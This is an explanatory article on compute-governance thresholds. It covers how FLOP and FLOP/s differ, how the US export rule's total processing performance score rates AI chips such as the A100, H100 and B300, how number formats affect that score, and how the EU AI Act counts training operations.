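# Performance Thresholds in Operations per Second: Defining and Updating Them for Compute Governance

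## Operations per second and the rules that use them

A performance threshold is a computing speed above which the law imposes some duty. If a chip, or a group of chips, is faster than the threshold, the exporter may need a licence, for example, or the owner may have to file a report or admit an inspector. Such thresholds are a common tool of compute governance, which means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which companies do on thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) working together in a data centre. Governments can find out how fast a company's chips are much more easily than they can see what its software is doing.

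Performance is usually measured in operations per second. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. AI chips mostly work with floating-point numbers, which are stored in a form of scientific notation, and an operation on these numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The broader abbreviation OP also covers operations on whole numbers.

### Amount and speed

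FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

People often confuse the total number of operations with operations per second, partly because the abbreviation "FLOPS" can stand for either. Under a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, readers had to work out whether a figure of 10^23 "flops" for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was an amount or a speed. One reader concluded that it had to be an amount because the fastest supercomputer in the world managed only about 10^18 FLOP/s. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends writing FLOP for the total and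 FLOP/s for the speed of a chip.

Time connects the two. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells developers that they can estimate the computation behind a model by multiplying four things: the number of chips, the seconds the chips ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips really achieved. Turned around, the same formula gives the length of a training run:

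training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

A cluster, a group of chips that works as one system, needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak of one H100 close to 10^15 FLOP/s and names xAI's site in Memphis as the first to reach that many H100s, in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations each second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take about 58 days at 20% utilisation and about 19 days at 60%.

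The Commission uses the formula in the other direction. In one of its examples, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates.

### What counts as one operation

Most of the arithmetic inside a neural network consists of weighted sums. To compute one, the chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Each of these steps is a multiply-accumulate, written D = A × B + C. AI chips contain large numbers of small circuits built for this step, called multiply-accumulate units. Each unit can perform one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock (Qualcomm, 2024), which is usually counted as two operations. A unit that ticks a billion times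 a second can therefore perform two billion operations per second, and a chip with 100,000 such units can perform 200 trillion, or 200 TOPS.

Counting the step as two is a somewhat odd convention, because processors with a "fused" multiply-add finish the whole step as quickly as a single multiplication or addition (Higham, 2023). According to Higham, a mathematician, a flop originally meant the whole step, multiplication and addition together, until the 1989 edition of a textbook redefined it and the new usage spread.

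The choice of definition changes any chip's score by a factor of two. Nvidia gives its A100, the generation before the H100, a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. An answer in the *A100* thread on Nvidia's developer forum divides this into 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions. The same chip would score 156 trillion under the older definition.

A legal text has to specify how it counts operations. The US export rule for AI chips does this in its scoring formula, which multiplies the number of multiply-accumulates per second by two. According to a technical note, the factor of two follows industry practice on datasheets. The rule's wording appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

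The score also depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers, meaning their type and their length in bits. FP16 and FP32 are floating-point numbers of 16 and 32 bits, and INT8 is an 8-bit whole number. Extra bits allow finer precision or a wider range but require more circuitry and energy. In the MIT lecture *Memory and Evaluation Metrics*, Emer and Sze (2026) put the energy of one floating-point multiplication at 3.7 picojoules for 32 bits and 1.1 for 16 bits. For whole numbers, the energy falls from 3.1 picojoules at 32 bits to 0.2 at 8 bits. Shorter numbers therefore let a designer fit more multipliers into the same chip and power supply, and retrieve more numbers with each memory access.

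This is why an AI chip has several speeds. According to Erben and colleagues, switching from FP16 to FP8 usually doubles the speed. If the 29-day run above could use FP8 throughout, it would finish in about two weeks on the same hardware at the same utilisation. That may not be possible, because rounding errors grow as the numbers get shorter, and some training runs become unstable.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

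The speeds so far are peak speeds. Manufacturers calculate a peak speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the ticks per second and the operations per tick. This assumes that every unit is busy on every tick, which does not happen in real training. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically runs at 20% to 60% of peak, because the chip can move data through its memory only so fast and some calculations have to wait for the results of others.

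In Emer and Sze's figures, reading one 32-bit number from a computer's main memory takes 640 picojoules, more than 170 times the energy of multiplying it. They note that data movement often limits speed as well.

Some manufacturers now publish more than one performance figure for a chip. In *Completing the GPU Performance Picture*, a post for the chip maker AMD, Sander (2026) distinguishes the theoretical peak, the highest speed that a chip can sustain across matrix multiplications of different sizes, and the speed it typically attains. Datasheets may also list a "sparse" rating, which is higher than the ordinary peak because it counts operations that the chip skips.

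Theoretical peak speed is convenient for legal purposes because it is a property of the chip and does not depend on the software the owner runs. The US export rule uses it. However, two chips with the same peak can differ considerably in how much useful work they do. According to the formula for training time, doubling utilisation halves the length of a run without changing the peak speed that the threshold measures.

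### Three kinds of legal line

A law can set its number for a single chip, for a whole cluster, or for the total computation of a training run.

The 2025 text of the US export rule sets the threshold for chips at a "total processing performance" of 4,800, a score that combines a chip's peak speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. The duty falls on whoever ships the chip, and it applies before anyone has trained a model on it.

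A cluster threshold applies to the combined performance of a group of chips. The United States introduced one in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers data centres that supply computing power remotely to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a licence is required above 12 million points of the same score, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Some campaigners for an international pause also want cluster thresholds. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite 10^20 FLOP/s as a typical proposal, which is the speed of the cluster in the example above.

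Training thresholds count the total operations used to train a model, rather than operations per second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission and evaluate the model, among other duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it.

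Each threshold has a limitation. A chip threshold doesn't account for quantity, so a buyer can sometimes make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A cluster threshold does account for quantity, but it can't distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions, because the cluster's speed is the same for both. A training threshold applies to the activity regulators care about most, but it depends heavily on the developer's own records.

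The thresholds can also support one another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster's specifications show whether it could train a system of a given size, and that regulators can use the hardware to check whether developers respect a limit on training compute. Converting that limit into one on cluster performance requires assumptions about utilisation and training time. Suppose a treaty is meant to prevent training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If its drafters assume 40% utilisation and no runs longer than 100 days, they can allow clusters of up to about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If developers are willing to train for a year, the limit has to fall to about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues say leading runs usually last two to four months and think runs of more than a year are unlikely, but a legal limit on cluster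 performance would give developers a reason to train for longer.

### Why regulators use hardware speed, and why the number goes out of date

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI through hardware because officials can count chips and anyone can measure their specifications. They contrast this with researchers' talent, another input to AI, which has no good measure.

A chip's design fixes its peak speed, so an exporter can read the speed from a datasheet before the sale. In some cases, BIS accepts a datasheet from an approved designer as evidence that a chip falls below the threshold. Heim rightly says that developers can also estimate the total operations in a training run in advance, because they plan expensive runs carefully. But those plans change halfway through a run, and an outsider would need to see them.

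A fixed speed threshold becomes outdated as hardware improves. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has roughly held for computing speed as well. At that pace, chips become 16 times faster in eight years, and a threshold that once covered only the most powerful machines ends up covering ordinary products. This has already happened with US controls on earlier computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a measure in millions of operations per second with one in trillions and set new control levels.

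Better software is a reason to lower the threshold over time, even though faster hardware is a reason to raise it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months, so chips that are safely below the threshold today may be enough to train a dangerous model in a few years. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on whether the rule is meant to single out the fastest equipment or to keep a certain level of AI capability under control.

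Faster chips affect thresholds on training compute less than thresholds in FLOP/s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic on any chip, and a faster chip only makes it quicker and cheaper. For that reason, Heim finds it "somewhat misplaced" that the AI Act lists hardware efficiency among the grounds for changing its threshold. A fixed threshold in FLOP/s, however, covers more hardware as chips get faster.

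People who write a speed threshold must make three choices, the first of which is what counts as an operation. They must specify in the law whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, whether whole-number arithmetic counts, and whether an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. The European Commission counts all operations equally when it adds up a training run, whatever the length of the numbers, while the US export score gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

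The second choice is which rating of the hardware to use, since the theoretical peak, the sparse rating and a measured speed can differ widely for the same chip. The third is when the number changes and who can change it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the training threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. BIS can act faster. Its November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards.

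## How the US export rule scores a chip

An American exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods and technologies, to find out whether a product needs a licence. AI chips come under entry 3A090, which covers graphics processors (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI), tensor processing units, neural processors and chips whose circuits the buyer can reprogram. The main test is the same for all of them, and the entry applies if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more.

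The definition of TPP takes up less than a page of technical notes. For most chips, the calculation comes down to one multiplication.

### The formula step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the score of a processing unit as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the unit can perform each second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the TOPS figure on a datasheet counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, while MacTOPS counts it as one.

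Nvidia's A100, with its advertised 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, has a MacTOPS of 156. An exporter who starts from the datasheet can leave out the 2, because the manufacturer has already applied it:

TPP = datasheet speed in TOPS × bit length

For the A100, this gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Doubling the datasheet's 312 first would wrongly give 9,984. But according to the notes, 2 × MacTOPS only "may correspond" to the datasheet figure. If a manufacturer counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, the exporter would have to double the datasheet figure.

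The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, A and B in the expression D = A × B + C. If one is longer than the other, the longer one counts, so a circuit that multiplied a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input would have a bit length of 16. The lengths of C and D make no difference, although AI chips often multiply short numbers and keep the running total in a longer format so that rounding errors don't build up. The A100, for example, can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, and the exporter still uses a bit length of 16.

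Most AI chips support several number formats, and the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. On 64-bit numbers, the A100 reaches 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, which would give a score of only 1,248. On 8-bit whole numbers, it reaches 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. The 16-bit and 8-bit scores are equal because the chip performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. BIS illustrates the threshold with the same relationship, explaining that a chip can reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

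If a chip has more than one processing unit, the exporter adds up their scores. Two units that score 2,500 each give the chip a score of 5,000, which is above the threshold, although neither unit would reach it alone. Without this step, a designer could avoid the threshold by dividing a large processor into several small ones on the same chip.

The notes use a chip's theoretical peak speed, which they assume is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. If a chip has both dense and sparse ratings, the dense one counts. A manufacturer that overstates a chip's speed could bring it above the threshold, but understating the speed would not reliably keep it below, because the definition refers to the most the hardware could do.

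### The scores of three Nvidia chips

The H100 succeeded the A100 as Nvidia's main chip for training AI models. The H20 is a much slower relative that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Nvidia's dense ratings at 16 bits give the following scores:

| Chip | Trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | MacTOPS | TPP | TPP as a share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 156 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100 | 989 | 494.5 | 15,824 | 330% |
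| H20 | 148 | 74 | 2,368 | 49% |

The A100 and the H100 score above the 4,800 threshold, and the H20 scores below it. Nvidia would have to cut the H100's peak speed by about 70% to bring it under the threshold, but the A100's by only 4%.

The H100's score also depends slightly on rounding. Nvidia lists its dense speed at 8 bits as 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, eight points more than the 16-bit figure in the table. Strictly, the higher number is the chip's TPP. The difference doesn't matter in practice for a chip so far above the threshold, but a designer aiming for 4,799 would have to account for rounding.

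The entry covers chips that score 4,800 or more, as well as chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) is high enough. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt from the lower limits, so the entry covers them only if they score 4,800 or more. Even then, the 2025 text made them eligible for licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without an individual licence if certain conditions are met.

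### The 2022 wording and why BIS replaced it

The threshold of 4,800 is older than TPP. It first appeared in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created entry 3A090 and measured chips in "bits x TOPS". Like TPP, this measure multiplied speed by bit length, and it used the theoretical peak, the dense rating and the format with the highest result. The rule also gave the same example of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. To be covered, a chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a condition that BIS later dropped.

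The original text was much harder to apply. It had separate paragraphs for processors that execute instructions, for simpler circuits it called "primitive computational units", for analogue circuits, and for chips that combined them. Operations included additions, multiplications, and "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", which rearrange or compare the individual ones and zeros in a number.

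The rule had a special formula for primitive units, which included multiply-accumulate units. A unit that updated its output based on N inputs counted as performing 2N − 1 operations, and any adjustable weight stored in the unit counted as an input. On a literal reading, a multiply-accumulate with the three inputs A, B and C came to five operations, or three if the running total C didn't count as an input. The usual datasheet figure is two.

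The 2022 definition of bit length caused a similar problem. It used the longest input or output of the operation, while the current definition uses only the inputs to the multiplication. A chip that performs 150 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and produces 32-bit results would score 2,400 based on input length, but 4,800 based on output length. The 2022 wording pointed to the higher score, which would have put the chip on the threshold. But BIS's example, in which a chip needs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to reach 4,800, works only if the outputs are no longer than the inputs.

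The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and answered those about AI chips when it revised the entry in October 2023. One commenter pointed out that the measure depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry does not use consistently. Another asked whether "bit-manipulation" was meant to include any kind of data processing. Others wanted a formula, or guidance on scoring programmable chips, which have no fixed arithmetic until the buyer configures them. Some commenters also worried that smaller companies would fail to understand the rule, or would stop legal exports out of caution.

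BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow its rules, but it agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide with the help of its technical advisory committee on information systems, but decided it was better to simplify the calculation in the legal text. The resulting metric, TPP, counts only multiply-accumulates, and its definition specifies how many operations each one counts as.

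This was a clear improvement for ordinary AI chips, whose makers already publish the figure that the formula needs, but it also made the measure narrower. Analogue circuits represent numbers as continuous signals, so they have no natural bit length. Under the 2022 text, exporters multiplied the speed of these circuits by 8. The 2025 notes contain no such rule, so it's unclear how an exporter should score an analogue AI chip.

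### Where 4,800 came from

BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing military uses of advanced computing, including nuclear weapons design, missile simulation, signals intelligence and surveillance. These are reasons to restrict fast chips, but they don't explain why the threshold should be 4,800 rather than 4,000 or 6,000, because none of them becomes possible at that particular speed.

More likely, BIS chose both the 4,800 threshold and the original requirement for communication between chips with the A100 in mind. The A100 was Nvidia's standard data-centre AI chip when BIS was preparing the rule, and its score is 4,992, just over the threshold. In BIS's example, the threshold corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a round number slightly below the A100's 312 trillion. The communication requirement, 600 gigabytes per second, exactly matches Nvidia's rating for the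 A100's links.

One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for its current controls on electronics and computers. BIS replied that it tries to share the background and aims of such controls with its advisory committees, particularly in closed sessions. This may help the companies on the committees, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether the 4,800 threshold is still right. If BIS chose that number to catch the A100, the threshold is based on what the best widely available chip could do in 2020, when Nvidia released it, and not directly on how much computing power is dangerous.

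BIS accepted in 2023 that control parameters may need to be re-evaluated over time, but it kept the 4,800 threshold when it replaced the formula. The threshold was still in the entry in 2025.

### Who works out the score

In most cases, the exporter can rely on the chip designer's published figures. This is riskier for factories that make chips from other companies' designs, and for companies that package and test those chips, because a customer could send a factory the design of a powerful AI chip and describe it as something harmless.

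In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof for these manufacturers. To export a chip made with advanced production technology, they must presume that it is a data-centre chip above the threshold unless they can show otherwise. A customer's assurance is not enough. They can use a datasheet or statement of the chip's TPP and performance density only if it comes from a designer that BIS has approved or that meets its conditions for authorised designers.

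Without such a statement, the manufacturer could use the number of transistors instead of speed. Under the 2025 text, the presumption did not apply to a finished chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors if the factory packaged it outside China and other embargoed destinations, or if an approved company packaged it. For comparison, the A100 has about 54 billion. The manufacturer could estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the maximum number of transistors the production process can fit into a square millimetre. This tends to overstate the total, so a result below the limit is reliable. In borderline cases, the manufacturer could count the transistors in the design file.

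For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, the 2025 text raised the limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. It set no higher figure for 2028, apparently by oversight. The November 2026 rule gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the parent company's headquarters can matter as well as the designer's own location.

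### What a score above the line triggers

Whether a chip above 4,800 needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will receive it. In 2022, the requirement applied to exports to China. In 2023, BIS added more countries, including those under a US arms embargo and others that raise concerns about national security or missile technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule" extended the requirement worldwide, but the government never enforced that rule.

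The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the worldwide requirement in November 2026. The earlier country list applies again, and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. An exporter also needs a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the chips are going, so selling a chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe requires one.

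An exporter cannot avoid the requirement by putting the chip inside a larger product. A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain even one chip above the limit. A commenter objected that this was too broad for civilian products, but BIS kept it because exporters could otherwise get around the threshold by shipping chips inside servers. The entry applies to general-purpose computers. BIS said in 2023 that it would not classify network routers or DNA-sequencing machines under 4A090, even if they contained a fast enough chip.

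BIS can approve an export that needs a licence, but it originally presumed that it would refuse most applications for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched to case-by-case review for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A TPP of 21,000 corresponds to about 1,310 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, a third faster than an H100. An H100 scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so it still needs a licence for China, but its speed no longer rules out case-by-case review.

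The formula has stayed the same through these policy changes. The January 2026 rule takes its definition of TPP from the technical notes to entry 3A090. The regulations, as reproduced in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, an online service for traders, also refer licence applicants to those notes. Applicants must state each product's total TPP, which is the sum of its chips' scores, so a server with eight H100s has a total of 126,592. In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS announced changes concerning destinations, data centres and the presumption for manufacturers, but no new way of scoring chips. The rule's data-centre threshold also uses TPP.

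## How number formats change the score

A chip that works with numbers of several lengths can have a different speed for each, and these have to be reduced to one legal score. The simplest method is a plain count, in which every operation counts as one whether the numbers have 4 bits or 64. TPP is a bit-weighted count, which multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit or four 4-bit operations.

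In its datasheet for the A100, Nvidia (2021) lists these dense speeds:

| Format | Plain count (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| INT8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| INT4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |

The speed doubles each time the length halves. The plain count therefore quadruples between 16 bits and 4 bits, while TPP stays the same.

Under a plain count of operations per second in the fastest format, Nvidia could cut the A100's score from 1,248 to 312 by removing its whole-number formats. The chip would still train models at 16 bits as fast as before, and its TPP would not change. A plain count can also understate the difference between chips. The H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100 at both 16 and 8 bits, but because it has no 4-bit arithmetic, its plain count is 1,979, only 1.6 times the A100's.

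Over longer periods, plain counts exaggerate progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) criticises "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of progress that is named after Nvidia's chief executive. One version compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a 2016 chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations on a 2024 chip, a thousandfold gain. The second figure is also a sparse rating, which is twice the dense one. Weighting the dense ratings by bit length gives scores of 304 and 40,000, a gain of about 130-fold. The rest of the thousandfold gain came from shorter numbers and skipped zeros, and designers cannot shorten numbers indefinitely.

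Bit weighting works on the A100 because wiring that delivers one 16-bit number to the chip's multipliers per clock cycle can deliver two 8-bit numbers instead. TPP equals the number of input bits, in trillions, that the multipliers receive each second. The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, each on two 16-bit inputs, so its multipliers receive 4,992 trillion bits per second and its TPP is 4,992.

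A multiplier circuit shrinks faster than the numbers it multiplies. In Emer and Sze's figures, a whole-number multiplication takes about 16 times less energy at 8 bits than at 32, although the numbers are only a quarter as long. Halving the length can therefore more than double the speed if the designer supplies enough wiring, and TPP is then no longer the same in every format.

### Chips that break the pattern

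The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has the same TPP at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The B300, a later version, matches the B200's speed at FP16 and FP8 but runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8. Based on Nvidia's specifications for eight-chip servers, each B200 performs 9,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, and each B300 performs 13,500 trillion.

AMD's MI355X, a 2025 competitor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has a dense speed of about 10,066 trillion operations per second at both FP6 and FP4, according to AMD's brochure. FP6 therefore gets a higher score for the same number of operations because it is the longer format. Blackwell chips run FP6 only as fast as FP8.

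The table below gives the TPP at each format, rounded to the nearest hundred. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and its scores come from Nvidia's dense ratings.

| Format | B200 | B300 | MI355X | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 40,300 | 64,000 |
| FP8 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 40,300 | 140,000 |
| INT8 | 36,000 | 1,200 | 40,300 | not listed |
| FP6 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 60,400 | 105,000 |
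| FP4 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 40,300 | 140,000 |
| **Legal score** | **36,000** | **54,000** | **60,400** | **140,000** |
| **Format that fixes it** | FP16, FP8, INT8 or FP4 | FP4 | FP6 | FP8 or FP4 |

A chip's legal score is its highest result across number formats, so the B300's score comes from FP4 and that of AMD's MI355X comes from FP6. The MI355X scores higher even though the B300 is a third faster at FP4. Without FP6, the MI355X's score would fall by a third, to below the B300's.

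The score also depends on the exact version of a chip. For the B300s in its 72-chip GB300 rack, Nvidia lists a higher total, equal to 15,000 trillion FP4 operations per second per chip, which gives a TPP of 60,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. That implies a TPP of about 56,000. An exporter therefore needs the ratings for the particular product, since products called "B300" can have scores that differ by about a tenth.

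Designers had commercial reasons for these choices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), Nvidia increased the B300's FP4 speed by sacrificing speed in other formats, including INT8. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists the B300's dense INT8 speed as 154 trillion operations per second and its FP64 speed as 1.2 trillion, down from 37 trillion on the B200. AMD made a similar trade. According to heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*, it halved the speed of FP64 matrix arithmetic, which scientific simulations use but AI does not.

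These trade-offs are a strong argument for BIS's practice of using the highest-scoring format. If the rule measured only INT8, the B300 would score about a quarter as high as the A100, even though it is about seven times as fast at FP16.

### When the format decides the outcome

All four chips in the table are far above 4,800, so the export rule covers them whichever format is used. But the format can affect how BIS treats an application to sell a smaller version to China. In January 2026, BIS set a limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, and it still presumes that it will refuse most applications for chips above that limit (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026).

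Nvidia's rumoured B30A would have been such a chip. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis, describes it as roughly half a B300 in performance and price, and reports that President Trump declined to allow its sale to China. Half a B300 would score 18,000 at FP8 but 27,000 at FP4, and because the higher figure counts, it would exceed the limit. Half a B200 would be as fast at FP8 and FP16 but would pass, because it would score no more than 18,000 in any format. Both chips would have about 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, well below the January 2026 limit of 6,500, so only the additional FP4 speed would keep half a B300 out of case-by-case review.

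The Institute for Progress objects that TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, because it treats speeds in different formats as directly comparable. The B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 if both use FP8. If the B300 uses FP4 and the H200 uses its fastest format, FP8, the ratio is 6.8 in unweighted operations per second and 3.4 in TPP. The actual speedup depends on how much of a job the B300 can do at FP4, so none of these ratios holds for all work.

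The same choice affects estimates of national computing power. The institute calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips ran at FP8, and 49 times as much if they ran at FP4. Its earlier estimate, in TPP, was 31 times. The TPP formula gives the same result however widely companies use FP4, so the figure's position between the other two doesn't indicate how much they use it.

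### Mixed inputs and shared scale factors

A developer can save memory by storing a model's weights in 4 bits while keeping its activations, the intermediate values that pass through the network, in 8 bits. Multiplying a weight by an activation then counts as an 8-bit operation, because the longer input sets the bit length.

This is not a problem on an H100, which has no 4-bit multipliers. The Institute for Progress explains that such a chip can store the weights in 4 bits and still do the arithmetic in FP8, which saves the developer memory without changing the chip's score.

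A chip could instead have special multipliers for one 4-bit and one 8-bit input. These circuits are smaller than full 8-bit multipliers, so a designer could fit more of them into the same area. Suppose a chip performs 500 trillion operations per second on two 8-bit inputs and 750 trillion on mixed ones. Its scores are 4,000 and 6,000, so adding the mixed format brings it above 4,800. If the rule used the average input length, 6 bits, the mixed score would be only 4,500.

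Averaging the two input lengths would better reflect the number of bits that enter the multipliers, but it would let a designer lower the score by shortening only one input. Using the longer length prevents this but overstates the hardware needed when the lengths differ.

In other formats, the average length of a number is not a whole number of bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, too few for the range of numbers in a neural network, so block formats give each group of numbers a shared scale factor. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit factor, so each number takes an average of 4.25 bits. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits. Nvidia says Blackwell supports both formats, as well as FP4 without a shared factor.

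BIS's notes do not mention scale factors. The more natural reading is that the bit length is 4, because the chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers before applying the scale factors to the sum of a block. Counting the shared scale-factor bits would raise the B300's score by an eighth, from 54,000 to 60,750. This difference could determine whether a chip near the threshold needs a licence. A chip that performs 1,100 trillion NVFP4 operations per second would score 4,400 with 4 bits and 4,950 with 4.5.

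Nvidia's TF32 format raises the opposite question. Programs store TF32 numbers in 32 bits, but the chip uses only 19 of those bits when it multiplies them. The A100 performs 156 trillion TF32 operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992 with a bit length of 32 and 2,964 with a bit length of 19. The choice doesn't affect the A100's score, because the chip also reaches 4,992 in other formats, but it would affect the score of a chip whose only fast format was TF32. BIS could settle both questions by stating whether "bit length" refers to the bits in memory or to those that enter the multiplier.

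### Arithmetic without multiplication

The shortest possible number has one bit. The A100's matrix circuits support a one-bit format, according to slides from the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory (ALCF, 2021). For one-bit numbers, the chip doesn't need an ordinary multiplier. It can combine pairs of bits with a simple logical operation and then count the ones in the results.

If the bits stand for 0 and 1, the logical operation AND gives their product, because the result is 1 only when both inputs are 1. It is therefore reasonable to treat the step as a multiply-accumulate with a bit length of 1. This question did not arise under the 2022 export rule, which explicitly included bitwise operations. The current notes refer only to "multiply-accumulate computation", so a company could argue that a chip restricted to logical operations performs none.

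Lookup tables are harder to classify. Suppose a model's weights are all 0 or 1, and the chip takes four inputs at a time. Each weight determines whether the chip adds an input or ignores it, so there are only 16 possible sums. The chip can compute these sums once and store them in a table. It can then use each group of four weights to look up the matching sum, so one lookup replaces four multiply-accumulates.

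Read literally, the rule gives the lookups a score of zero because they contain no multiplication. It could also be read as counting each lookup as the four multiply-accumulates it replaces, in which case a chip that made 100 trillion such lookups per second with 8-bit inputs would score 100 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 6,400. The second reading suits the rule's purpose better, because the owner gets the same result from either circuit. BIS could adopt it by counting any step that produces the same output as a multiply-accumulate. It would then need a rule for the work of filling the table, which could be a large share of the total if the chip used each table only a few times.

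### Integer operations in the law

TPP applies to whole-number and floating-point arithmetic alike. Laws that count the total operations in a training run differ on this point.

President Biden's 2023 executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53, a 2025 law regulating developers of the most advanced AI models, uses the same phrase. The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations, which it defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

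Taken literally, the EU definition leaves out integer operations in training. If a developer performed 3 × 10^25 operations, nine-tenths of them on 8-bit integers (INT8), the total would be 3 × 10^25 under the American wording but 3 × 10^24 under the EU definition, below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Heim recommended in 2024 that the EU refer simply to "operations", so that the threshold would not depend on the type of arithmetic.

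There are two legal arguments against this loophole. The first is that the Act describes floating-point numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, and a block of INT8 numbers with a shared scale factor could fit that description. The second is that multiplying the result by a floating-point scale factor "involves" a floating-point number, although this would bring in only the scaling step, not the integer multiplications before it. Neither argument works for integers without a scale factor.

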